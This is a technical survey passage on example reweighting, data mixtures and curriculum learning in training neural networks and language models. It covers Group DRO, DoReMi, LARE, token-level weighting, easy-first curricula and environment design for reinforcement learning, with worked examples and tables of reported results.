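Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, adaptive rules have no more influence on the outcome than fixed weights do. (ERM is empirical risk minimisation, or uniform training.) They define generalised reweighting as any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses with weights that may change at every step. This includes Group DRO.

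Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model trained with squared loss. It assumes more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. If the training loss goes to zero, the final parameters depend on the starting point and the training data but not on the example weights used at any step.

For example, suppose a linear model with three parameters, all starting at 0, is trained on two examples. One has the input (1, 0, 1) and the target 3, and the other has the input (0, 1, 1) and the target 0. The gradient for an example is always a multiple of its input, so training can only reach sums of multiples of the two inputs. Infinitely many settings of the parameters fit both examples, but only (2, −1, 1) is such a sum. If the loss reaches zero, training has therefore reached (2, −1, 1), however the example weights varied.

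Zhai and colleagues extend this result to very wide networks trained with squared loss, provided that each example's weight settles at some positive value. Networks this wide behave almost like linear models because their parameters barely move from their starting values. For logistic loss without a penalty, the extension covers only linear models. The decision boundary then converges to the max-margin direction if no example's weight fades to zero, the losses go to zero and the boundary's direction converges.

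The theorem's condition on the weights excludes some of the methods described earlier, such as small-loss selection, which can hold a weight at zero throughout training.

The theory also covers L2 regularisation. With squared loss and a very wide network, if the training loss falls below a small ε despite the penalty, the predictions differ from those of uniform training by on the order of √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a weak penalty, uniform training, fixed weights and Group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the three methods reached different parameters, and none fitted the data perfectly.

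The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. Ordinary networks may not behave like very wide ones. The theorems also describe training with no time limit, but many developers stop early.

### Stopping short of a perfect fit

Sagawa and colleagues had already encountered this problem when they tested Group DRO. Besides the bird photographs, they used pictures of celebrities, in which the model had to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In a third dataset, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are common in that dataset's contradictions, so a model can do well on average by looking for them.

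The table shows worst-group test accuracy, meaning accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Each cell gives the result for uniform training, then for Group DRO.

| Setting | Birds | Faces | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation, long training | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no gain from the penalty |
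| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Under standard settings, both methods correctly classified at least 99% of training examples even in the worst group. Group DRO then had almost no losses left to balance, and it gained nothing on faces and less than a point on sentence pairs. It gained 17 points on birds, which does not fit this pattern, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

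The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual L2 setting for birds and 1,000 times for faces, so the networks could no longer fit every image. The weights now had a large effect. Worst-group accuracy on the birds' training images fell to 35.7% with uniform training but stayed at 97.5% with Group DRO. Regularisation therefore made the problem worse on its own, and helped only when combined with an objective that protected the rare groups. With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was one to three points lower than that of uniform training.

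Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest bird group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups, which raised worst-group accuracy on birds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A simpler remedy does almost as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group down to the size of the smallest and trained as usual. In the bird dataset, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They also tried keeping all the data and sampling from each group equally often. In their fourth dataset, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not.

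| Worst-group accuracy | Faces | Birds | Sentence pairs | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal draws from each group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO clearly leads only on the sentence pairs. Training on the smaller datasets is also about seven times faster. In a synthetic test, the model trained on groups of equal size relied on the right feature. Drawing groups equally often achieved this only with careful early stopping.

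The result for uniform training is perhaps more surprising, because the table above shows a gap of only 1.6 points between it and Group DRO on birds. In Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison, for which they tuned every method, the gap was almost 28 points, with uniform training at 63.7% and Group DRO at 91.4%. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, trying 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size for each method, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Much of the apparent benefit of the changed objective on birds may therefore have come from the choice of settings. Choosing settings this way also needs group labels. When they chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

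Deleting 95% of the bird photographs can help because it can move the max-margin boundary, which depends on the most extreme points of each group. A large group contains more extreme points than a small one and can push the boundary further. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for max-margin classifiers, balancing the groups by deletion lowers the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

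### Changing the loss or the last layer

Wang and colleagues kept all the data and let the network fit it perfectly, but replaced the loss. They attribute the fading effect of the weights to the exponential tail of the logistic loss, and propose losses that fall more slowly, such as 1/z for margins z above 1. With this loss, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, which still matters when margins are large. With an exponential tail, the same weight is equivalent to subtracting 4.6 from the margin, which matters less as margins grow.

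On the two data points, gradient descent with this loss brings the heavier point's margin to about 4.6 times the other's (the cube root of 100). The boundary settles at about −0.65 and stays there however long training continues.

The cube root also affects the choice of weights. If one class has ten times as many examples as the other, the standard correction gives the rare class a weight of 10. In the linear setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, the weight has to be on the order of 1,000 for the classifier to treat both classes equally well.

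Their proofs cover only linear models, so they tested networks on images of cats and dogs and on a small sample of the celebrity faces. They trained without regularisation until the networks fitted every training image. Reweighting made little difference with cross-entropy but consistently helped with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Discarding data until the classes were balanced was again highly competitive.

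Retraining only the last layer of a network is another option. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first tested what a network had learned from the bird photographs under uniform training. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

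They therefore froze the rest of the network and retrained the last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes, and they report that it matches or beats the leading methods. The images have to be new to the network, because reusing the training images gave significantly worse results. Like the methods that learn weights from clean data, this one depends on a small set of carefully labelled examples.

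It also fails if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could not use the network's features to tell cars from trucks with high accuracy.

### When the loss cannot reach zero

Example weights change what a network finally learns mainly when training leaves the loss well above zero on some examples. Fitting one example better can then mean fitting another worse, so the weights help determine the final model. If training brings the loss close to zero on every example, and the loss has an exponential tail, the weights mostly affect how fast the network trains and what it has learned if training stops early.

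The experiments in this section used at most about 270,000 training examples and passed through them several times, often until the network had fitted them all. Language model pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word, usually makes roughly a single pass over a very large collection of text. Each passage is then new to the model, which gets no further passes in which to memorise it.

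Language also has ambiguity that no model can remove. Sagawa and colleagues give generative models, which include language models, as an example of models that cannot approach zero training loss. Suppose "she opened the" is followed by "door" 60 times in a corpus and by "window" 40 times, and nothing earlier in the text shows which is coming. The best prediction is 60% for "door", which gives an average loss of about 0.67 on that word. If all the "window" sentences come from a source with a domain weight of 3, the best prediction becomes 67% for "window", and further training moves the model closer to that figure.

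Example weights can again lose their effect during fine-tuning, because many passes over a few thousand examples may drive the loss on all of them close to zero, as happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT. A developer can check for this by recording the unweighted training loss for each group or source.

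## Does reweighting help in training language models?

Pretraining leaves the loss well above zero, so weights should still affect what a language model learns in its single pass through the text, but they may not make it a better model. Developers have tried weighting whole sources, single examples and single tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time). Most published results are positive, but they come mainly from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and some of the gains shrink or disappear when compared with a better fixed mixture.

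### Setting the mixture with a small model

Choosing domain weights by trial and error would take many full training runs. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use two small models instead:

1. Train a small reference model on the existing mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep computing its excess loss on each source, meaning its loss minus the reference model's. Raise the weights of sources with a high excess loss, using the Group DRO update.
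3. Average the domain weights over the proxy's whole run, and train the large model on sources in those proportions.

The adaptive rule runs only on the proxy, so the large model has a fixed objective.

Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.6 on web text and 2.0 on code, while the reference model has 3.5 and 1.5. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 1, a Group DRO update on the plain losses would raise the weight of web text to 0.83. The same update on the excess losses of 0.1 and 0.5 would instead raise the weight of code to 0.60, because the proxy has more left to learn on code.

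Xie and colleagues used models of 280 million parameters to set the mixture for one of 8 billion. Its average accuracy on a set of test tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the dataset's default weights, and it matched the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The share of general web text had risen from 11% to 61%. They also reported lower perplexity on every source, including those whose share had fallen. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the average loss per token.)

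Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi and other mixing methods with stratified sampling, which draws equally from every source. None of the methods consistently beat it on average perplexity. Each method relies on an estimate of how changing the mixture affects the losses, and Chen and colleagues found that these estimates were often inaccurate. However, their models had only 160 million parameters, and their average perplexity counted every source equally, which suits stratified sampling.

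Liang and colleagues re-ran DoReMi on a model of 1.5 billion parameters with their DataFlex software. The table gives log perplexity (lower is better) after training on 6 billion tokens.

| Mixture | All text | Common Crawl (web) | C4 (web) | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 4.22 | 4.28 | 4.53 | 3.55 | 2.64 |
| DoReMi | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.36 | 4.00 | 3.42 |

DoReMi did better than natural proportions on scientific papers, books and the two large web sources, but worse on Wikipedia, code and text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Its perplexity on code was more than twice as high as with natural proportions, which contradicts the 2023 finding that every source improves. After 30 billion tokens, DoReMi did better on six of the seven sources. But that comparison also has a problem, because the model trained on natural proportions had a higher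 loss on code, scientific papers and books than it had after 6 billion tokens, although more training should have lowered it.

Liang and colleagues also count DoReMi's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as an improvement. All their pretrained models scored between 25% and 26.1%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%, so these scores are almost no evidence of which mixture is better.

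Other methods adjust the mixture while the main model trains. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) describes one that treats each source as a slot machine with an unknown payout and updates its estimates from the current losses. Another fits a curve to each source's loss and draws more from the sources where further training seems likely to help most. In Liang and colleagues' runs, the slot-machine method had slightly worse overall perplexity than sampling in natural proportions after 6 billion tokens, but clearly better perplexity after 30 billion.

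### Giving low-loss sources more weight

In October 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, proposed a rule that leans the other way. Their method, LARE, keeps the mixture fixed and multiplies each source's loss by a weight:

weight of source i ∝ 1/√(recent average loss on source i)

The weights are equal while the learning rate warms up. The method then updates them at every step and rescales them to keep the average weight per token at 1. If web text has a loss of 3.0 and maths text has a loss of 0.5, maths text gets about 2.4 (√6) times the weight of web text. The method needs no proxy model because training already computes the losses.

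The square root comes from Li and colleagues' analysis of gradient noise in a simple classifier trained on data with a small share of wrong labels. If that share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the lowest achievable loss falls to about a tenth, and the typical size of the random errors in the gradient falls to about a third, which is roughly the square root of a tenth. Dividing by the square root of the loss therefore evens out the noise from different sources. Li and colleagues use this analysis to motivate the rule and don't claim that language models must behave the same way.

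DoReMi and LARE can both work because DoReMi responds to excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds a reference model's, while LARE responds to the whole loss. If the loss on maths text is 0.5 and the reference model reaches 0.2, the loss is low but the excess loss is fairly high, so both methods may favour maths. DoReMi also changes how much of each source the model trains on, whereas LARE changes the size of the updates the model receives from it.

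In the ten-point example, drawing a point more often and weighting it more heavily gave the same expected gradient. Li and colleagues point out that the weight also acts as a separate learning rate for each source. For a linear model with two sources that do not affect each other, they prove that if each source has its own best learning rate, no other mixture with a single shared rate can match the losses on both. Real sources do affect each other, so the proof shows only that weights can achieve something a new mixture cannot.

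Li and colleagues trained models of about 1.6 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web and maths text. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for runs that used the Muon optimiser.

| Share of maths text | Weights | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Equal | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| 12.5% | LARE | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| 12.5% | Maths fixed at 4 times | 32.1% | 43.3% |
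| 25% | Equal | 32.2% | 43.7% |
| 25% | LARE | 32.1% | 55.2% |
| 50% | Equal | 31.7% | 59.9% |
| 50% | LARE | 31.2% | 65.1% |

LARE raised the maths score by 12 points at the lowest share of maths text. But doubling that share, without weights, raised it by 16 points and gave nearly the same MMLU score. With AdamW, the more common optimiser, the doubled share scored higher than LARE at the original share on both tests, as did a fixed weight of 3 on maths. Much of LARE's advantage over the unweighted mixture therefore comes from that mixture having too little maths.

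The case for LARE is stronger when a developer has no more maths text to add. Li and colleagues had collected 17 billion tokens of maths text. Giving maths a quarter of a 240-billion-token run would take 60 billion tokens, so training would have to repeat the whole collection more than three times. LARE also avoids the extra runs needed to search for a good fixed weight.

The rule cannot detect when a source already has enough weight. When half the text came from maths, LARE lowered the MMLU score by 0.5 to 0.9 points under all three optimisers tested. In one of these runs, maths supplied about 43% of the tokens that counted towards the loss but had 68% of the total weight. Wu warns more generally that badly calibrated weights can overemphasise narrow signals at the expense of broader ability.

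The gains persisted with longer training. On a mixture with code added, LARE's lead on GSM8K was 14.8 points after 120 billion tokens and 17.1 points in a separate run of 240 billion. Its lead also grew on the other four tests, although it reached only 0.8 points on MMLU. Unlike in Byrd and Lipton's image networks, the effect of the weights showed no sign of fading.

Each result comes from a single run, and the longer runs used a new optimiser that Li and colleagues designed. A 12-point gain on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K is too large to be explained by which questions happen to be in the test, but MMLU differences below one point could be noise between runs. Li and colleagues did not compare LARE with DoReMi, and the method is too new to have been independently replicated.

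### Weighting each example by its loss

A source contains both repetitive and informative passages, which a domain weight cannot separate. In *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) weight the examples individually. Pretraining shows the model most examples only once, so the rule cannot use an example's past losses and works from the current batch alone:

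1. Rescale the losses to a range from −1 to 1, and call each result h.
2. Give each example a score s, equal to h + 1 or to 1, whichever is smaller.
3. Make each weight proportional to e^(s/r), with the weights in the batch summing to one.

The setting r starts high, which keeps the weights nearly equal, and falls during training. Three examples with h at −1, 0 and 1 have scores of 0, 1 and 1. Their weights are 31%, 34% and 34% when r = 10, and 16%, 42% and 42% when r = 1. As r falls, the easiest example loses weight, but the hardest gets no more than the middle one, which limits the damage from garbled text.

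The extra computation is close to zero. Sow and colleagues also tried a rule that favours examples with middling losses and another that favours those with very high or very low losses. Both rules gave worse average perplexity than equal weights at all three small model sizes tested.

They support the main rule with a convergence theorem, in which giving less weight to examples with little left to learn tightens the bound on the final loss. The theorem assumes that losses are convex and that one setting of the parameters minimizes the loss on every example. The second assumption fails for language, because no single prediction is best for both the "door" and "window" sentences in the earlier example. The theorem also uses each example's loss above its minimum, while the rule uses the whole loss, so under the rule a passage of random characters would keep its full weight.

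The experiments therefore matter more than the theory here.

| Model size | Training tokens | Tests | Equal weights | Loss-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | not compared here | 4 | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 100 billion | 19 | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| 7 billion | 175 billion | 19 | 49.8% | 51.1% |

The 1.4-billion-parameter model improved on 11 of the 19 tests and the 7-billion-parameter model on 14. If each test were a coin flip, 11 or more improvements would happen about a third of the time and 14 or more about 3% of the time. The larger model's result is more convincing, though scores on tests of similar skills tend to rise and fall together, so the tests are not independent as coin flips are.

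Sow and colleagues compared these two models only against equal weighting. At 300 million parameters, they also tried DoReMi. It scored 41.0% on its own, about the same as the loss-based example weights alone, and only 41.5% when the two were combined. This also gives DoReMi some independent support, based on test questions rather than perplexity.

The short training runs also limit what these results can show. The 7-billion model was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, and the longest LARE run used about 150. Qwen1.5-1.8B, a released model that Li and colleagues use for comparison, was trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, or about 1,200 per parameter. A rule that mainly speeds up learning could have an advantage at 25 tokens per parameter that disappears by 1,200.

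Liang and colleagues tested the rule again, this time in fine-tuning. They trained existing models on 100,000 instructions with answers, and the loss-based weights raised the MMLU score from 39.4% to 42.9% for Mistral-7B and from 31.9% to 45.3% for Llama-3.2-3B. The baselines are suspiciously low, since Mistral's developers reported about 60% before any fine-tuning. Even allowing for a different test format, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model, and the weights may have helped mainly by limiting the damage.

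The larger Qwen3-14B scored 72.2% when trained with the rule and 69.5% when trained on randomly selected examples. Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned with the rule scored 2.3 points higher than the original model, but the original had no fine-tuning, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the fine-tuning.

*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (Zhao, 2026) presents ADAPT, a method that measures an example's quality by similarity. ADAPT keeps every example and gives each its own learning rate, which changes as the model improves. Zhao argues that methods like DoReMi, which fix the data in advance, have to start again whenever the model or the task changes.

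*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* reports that ADAPT beat both these offline methods and earlier online ones, in pretraining and in instruction tuning. The comparisons give every method the same total number of arithmetic operations, so a method that uses more computation to calculate its weights has less left for training. This is a stricter test than giving every method the same number of tokens.

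### Selecting and weighting tokens

A high loss can mean that the model has something to learn or that the text is unpredictable. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for separating the two, called RHO-LOSS. It trains a small reference model on held-out data, then selects the examples on which the main model's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. A mislabelled image usually has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is low. On a large set of clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabelled, RHO-LOSS reached the accuracy of uniform training in 18 times fewer steps.

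Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same score to tokens in *Rho-1*. They trained a reference model on carefully chosen text, scored every token in a larger collection, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens towards the loss. The other tokens still served as context.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), multiplies each token's loss by the current model's probability for that token, so it needs no reference model. An example with three invented tokens shows how differently these rules behave.

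| Next token | Model's probability | Reference model's probability | Loss | Excess loss | Dynamic Fine-Tuning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a stock phrase | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Digit of a random serial number | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Next step in a calculation | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 2.08 | 0.10 |

The serial number and the calculation both have high loss, so a rule based on loss alone cannot separate them. *Rho-1* uses excess loss, which does separate them, so it would train on the calculation and skip the other two. Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives both the serial number and the calculation a low weight because both are unlikely.

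*Rho-1* reports gains of up to 30 points on maths tests after further pretraining on 15 billion tokens of maths web pages. The choice of reference text strongly affects such a result. A reference model trained on good worked solutions gives high scores to the tokens that worked solutions make predictable, much as a clean dataset determines the weights in Ren and colleagues' method. Part of the gain may therefore come from the reference text rather than from token selection itself. The method also requires training the reference model and running it over the whole collection.

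Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies the usual loss for each token, −ln p, by p, the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient of the usual loss is −∇p/p, which becomes very large when p is small, so a few odd tokens in the training answers can dominate an update. Multiplying by p, and treating that weight as a constant within each step, leaves −∇p, so training maximises the probability of the correct token instead of its logarithm. Wu, Zhou and colleagues report large gains over ordinary fine-tuning on maths tests, mostly with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that already had some skill in maths.

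That condition matters because a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a thousandth of its usual weight. The rule can strengthen predictions that already have moderate probability, but the model will be slow to learn facts to which it assigns low probability.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning also changes which prediction is best. In the same example, where "door" comes next 60% of the time, the usual loss is lowest when the model gives "door" a probability of 60%. Under Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a probability p for "door" scores 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1, so continued training pushes the model towards always predicting "door". That suits a maths problem with one right answer better than a task where the answers should vary.

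## How does a curriculum work, and when does order matter?

A curriculum changes when a model trains on each example. Its difficulty score ranks the examples, and its pacing function sets how many of them training can draw from at each step. Order makes little difference for ordinary image classifiers, although starting with easy examples can help when training is short or many labels are wrong. Order can also matter in reinforcement learning, where an agent may earn no reward on tasks that are too hard.

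### Difficulty scores and pacing functions

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Score every example and sort them from easiest to hardest.
2. At step t, use the pacing function to compute the size of the pool, g(t).
3. Draw a batch at random from the g(t) easiest examples and take a gradient step.
4. Return to step 2 until training ends.

A simple pacing function starts with a share b of the N examples and grows in a straight line. If training lasts T steps and the last example enters after a fraction a of them, then

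g(t) = N · min(1, b + (1 − b) · t/(aT))

With ten examples, 1,000 steps, b = 0.4 and a = 0.5, the pool holds four examples at the start, seven at step 250 and all ten from step 500.

This schedule also changes how often the model sees each example. If each step draws one example, the model sees the easiest about 133 times on average and the hardest 50 times, compared with 100 times each under uniform training. Although the final objective weights all ten equally, the run as a whole gives more weight to easier examples. An experiment that compares a curriculum with uniform training therefore changes both the order and the weights of the examples.

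*Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) sorts difficulty scores by whether they require a model and whether they depend on the task.

| | Needs no model | Needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the task | Sentence length, readability | Perplexity |
| Depends on the task | Disagreement among annotators | Loss on the task |

These scores can rank the same text in opposite ways. For example, a long list of common words is hard by length but may be easy by perplexity. Toborek and colleagues examined 107 strategies from 90 papers on language and concluded that many results are not comparable, because the papers use "curriculum" for different notions of difficulty and different schedules. Some schedules keep the early examples in the pool, as the algorithm above does, while others discard each set before moving to the next.

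When difficulty scores depend on the current model, as in self-paced learning, the average difficulty of the pool can fall simply because the model has improved. This makes it hard to establish that training moved from easy to hard examples.

### The dispute over starting small

The idea is older than deep learning. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language with relative clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". A recurrent network reads one word at a time and feeds its internal state back in as memory. To predict "see" rather than "sees", it had to retain the plural "boys" across the clause. When Elman trained it on the full language from the start, it failed even on the training sentences.

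He then divided training into five phases of 10,000 sentences and trained the network on each phase for five passes. The share of complex sentences rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences. Its final predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.852 to the estimated word probabilities, where 1 would be perfect. The schedule would not meet Bengio and colleagues' later definition of a curriculum, because the weight on simple sentences falls to zero.

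Elman got an equally good result without sorting the sentences. He used the full language throughout but erased the network's memory after every three or four words, then lengthened that span in stages until he stopped erasing the memory. The first phase now took 12 passes instead of five, because much of the input was noise to a network with such a short memory. He argued that in both cases the network first learns nouns, verbs and grammatical number from short stretches of text, and that this early learning rules out many false solutions later. He suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

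Other researchers could not reproduce the benefit. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, reported that recurrent networks could learn such languages without simplified input, and that delaying the complex sentences often made learning worse. Their longer study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), made the artificial language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. This increased the advantage of training on the full language from the start.

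Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because its initial connection strengths were too close to zero. Elman had reported varying those strengths, along with the learning rate and the architecture, so this may not be the whole explanation. But if a change of settings lets the network learn the full language from the start, starting small is at most one of several solutions.

### Why easy examples might help

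Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2009 and gave a reason to expect it to work. They compared a curriculum to a continuation method, which first minimises a smoothed version of a difficult objective and then gradually removes the smoothing. Training on easy examples first has a similar effect if those examples have a simpler loss surface.

Suppose the easy examples have a total loss of (θ − 4)² and the hard ones a total loss of θ²(θ − 4)². The sum is lowest at θ = 4, where it is zero, and has a poor local minimum near θ = 0.29, where it is about 14.9. If gradient descent starts at θ = 0 and takes small steps on all the examples, it stops near 0.29. If it uses only the easy examples first, θ moves to 4 and stays there when the hard ones are added.

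This works only if the easy examples lead towards the right minimum, and Elman had already described a case where they don't. The exclusive-or function takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If training leaves out the input (1, 1) until late, the other three cases also fit the simpler function "or", and the network learns that instead. When the fourth case is added, the network typically cannot switch to exclusive-or.

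Bengio and colleagues' experiments were small, but their results favoured curricula. In one, on geometric shapes, the network did best when it spent half of its 256 passes on the simple shapes. Because that network had seen a wider range of pictures than the one it was compared with, they also trained a network on the simple and harder shapes mixed together. This network still made more errors than the curriculum network. In another experiment, a small language model began with passages that used only the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more on each pass, up to 20,000. It ended slightly better at ranking the correct next word than a model that used the full vocabulary throughout.

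### Separating order from pool size

A fair test of order has to grow the pool of training examples at the same rate for every ordering. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) ran such a test on image classifiers in *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*. They scored each example's difficulty with either a network already trained on other images or an earlier run of the same network. Easy-first order sped up learning and sometimes raised final accuracy. Random order with the same pacing did about as well as ordinary training, and hard-first order did worse.

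*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) defines an example's difficulty as its loss under the best possible model. Ranking examples by the current model's loss can give a different order, since an example may have a high loss only because the model has not yet learned the pattern it belongs to.

A much larger comparison, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), did not find the same advantage. It combined 180 pacing functions with easy-first, hard-first and random order. The random version still starts with a small pool of examples and enlarges it, so any benefit it has cannot come from difficulty. The main difficulty score was how reliably networks classify an image correctly when it is left out of their training data.

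Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found that curricula brought only marginal gains on standard image datasets, and that adding examples in random order worked as well as or better than adding them easiest-first or hardest-first. The gains could therefore come entirely from gradually enlarging the training set. They also found that networks learn examples in a highly consistent order without any curriculum, so a designed order may add little.

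Reporting the best of many schedules can also produce an apparent gain that is due to luck. If all 180 schedules were equally good and each measured accuracy had a random error of 0.3 points, the best would appear about 0.8 points better than it was. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur allowed for this by applying the same selection to many ordinary runs.

Shortening training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352 changed the results. Easy-first order now beat ordinary training, while hard-first order did not. The same pattern appeared in full-length training on one dataset when between 20% and 80% of its labels were corrupted.

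When some labels are wrong, a curriculum may help more by changing the examples' weights than by ordering them. Mislabelled images tend to look hard, so they enter the pool late and the model sees them less often. In the ten-example schedule above, the hardest example gets half the draws it would get under uniform training, and if a were above 1, it would never enter the pool. A curriculum can then act much like small-loss selection, with the same risk of neglecting rare but correct examples.

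Short training is the more interesting case for single-pass language model pretraining, though Elgaar and Amiri describe the results there as mixed.

### Teachers that follow learning progress

A fixed schedule can move on too early or too late. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with a teacher, an algorithm that chooses the next task according to how fast the model is learning. The simplest measure of progress is how much the loss on a batch drops after one gradient step on that batch. A teacher that uses this measure can choose different tasks from one that uses the loss itself.

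| Task | Loss before the step | Loss after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Within reach | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Pure noise | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

The teacher chooses the task within reach over the noise, as RHO-LOSS would, but without a reference model.

A training step on a noisy batch can lower the loss on that batch through memorisation alone. Graves and colleagues therefore also tried measuring the drop on a fresh batch from the same task, which takes extra computation. The teacher mostly picks tasks with high recent progress but keeps sampling the rest, because a task that was too hard earlier may now be learnable.

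Graves and colleagues tested several such measures on recurrent networks with three families of tasks. In the best cases, the measures halved the time needed to reach a satisfactory level, but choosing tasks uniformly at random also worked surprisingly well. They suggested that the tasks on which the network is improving fastest already dominate its gradients, so even uniform sampling contains a kind of curriculum. This would fit the consistent learning order that Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur later found in image classifiers.

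### Generating environments for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a task can be too hard for an agent to learn anything from it. If an untrained agent never finds the exit of a maze, every attempt earns zero reward, so the rewards do not distinguish good moves from bad ones. Developers can often generate new mazes, so a curriculum can involve creating tasks as well as ordering them.

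Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED. It trains a generator that builds environments and two agents that act in them. The protagonist is the agent the developers want to train, and the antagonist serves as a comparison. The generator's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned:

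regret ≈ antagonist's return − protagonist's return

If a maze has no route to the exit, both agents earn 0, so the regret is 0. The regret is also near 0 if both solve the maze easily. If the antagonist earns 0.9 and the protagonist earns nothing, the regret is 0.9. The generator is therefore rewarded for mazes that are solvable but still too hard for the protagonist, and it has to find new ones as the protagonist improves. If it were rewarded only for the protagonist's failures, it could block the exit every time.

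Dennis and colleagues reported that the mazes grew more complex during training and that the resulting agents did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with simpler methods. But the regret estimate depends on the antagonist. If neither agent can yet solve a solvable maze, the maze's estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible one.

Prioritised level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel proposed in 2020, chooses which game levels an agent should play again. A program creates the levels at random, so the method doesn't train a generator. It ranks levels by the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return, and replays those with large errors more often. Because these error estimates go out of date as the agent learns, it also reserves some of its choices for levels the agent has not played recently. The method improved scores on new levels in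 a collection of video games. Like other error-based rules, it can favour levels with unpredictable rewards, which also produce large errors.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues treated the two methods as versions of the same idea and compared them. Selecting from randomly generated environments could beat PAIRED's trained generator. Their improved version scored new environments but trained the agent only on replayed ones, so the agent learned more from less data.

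### Parities, where order provably helps

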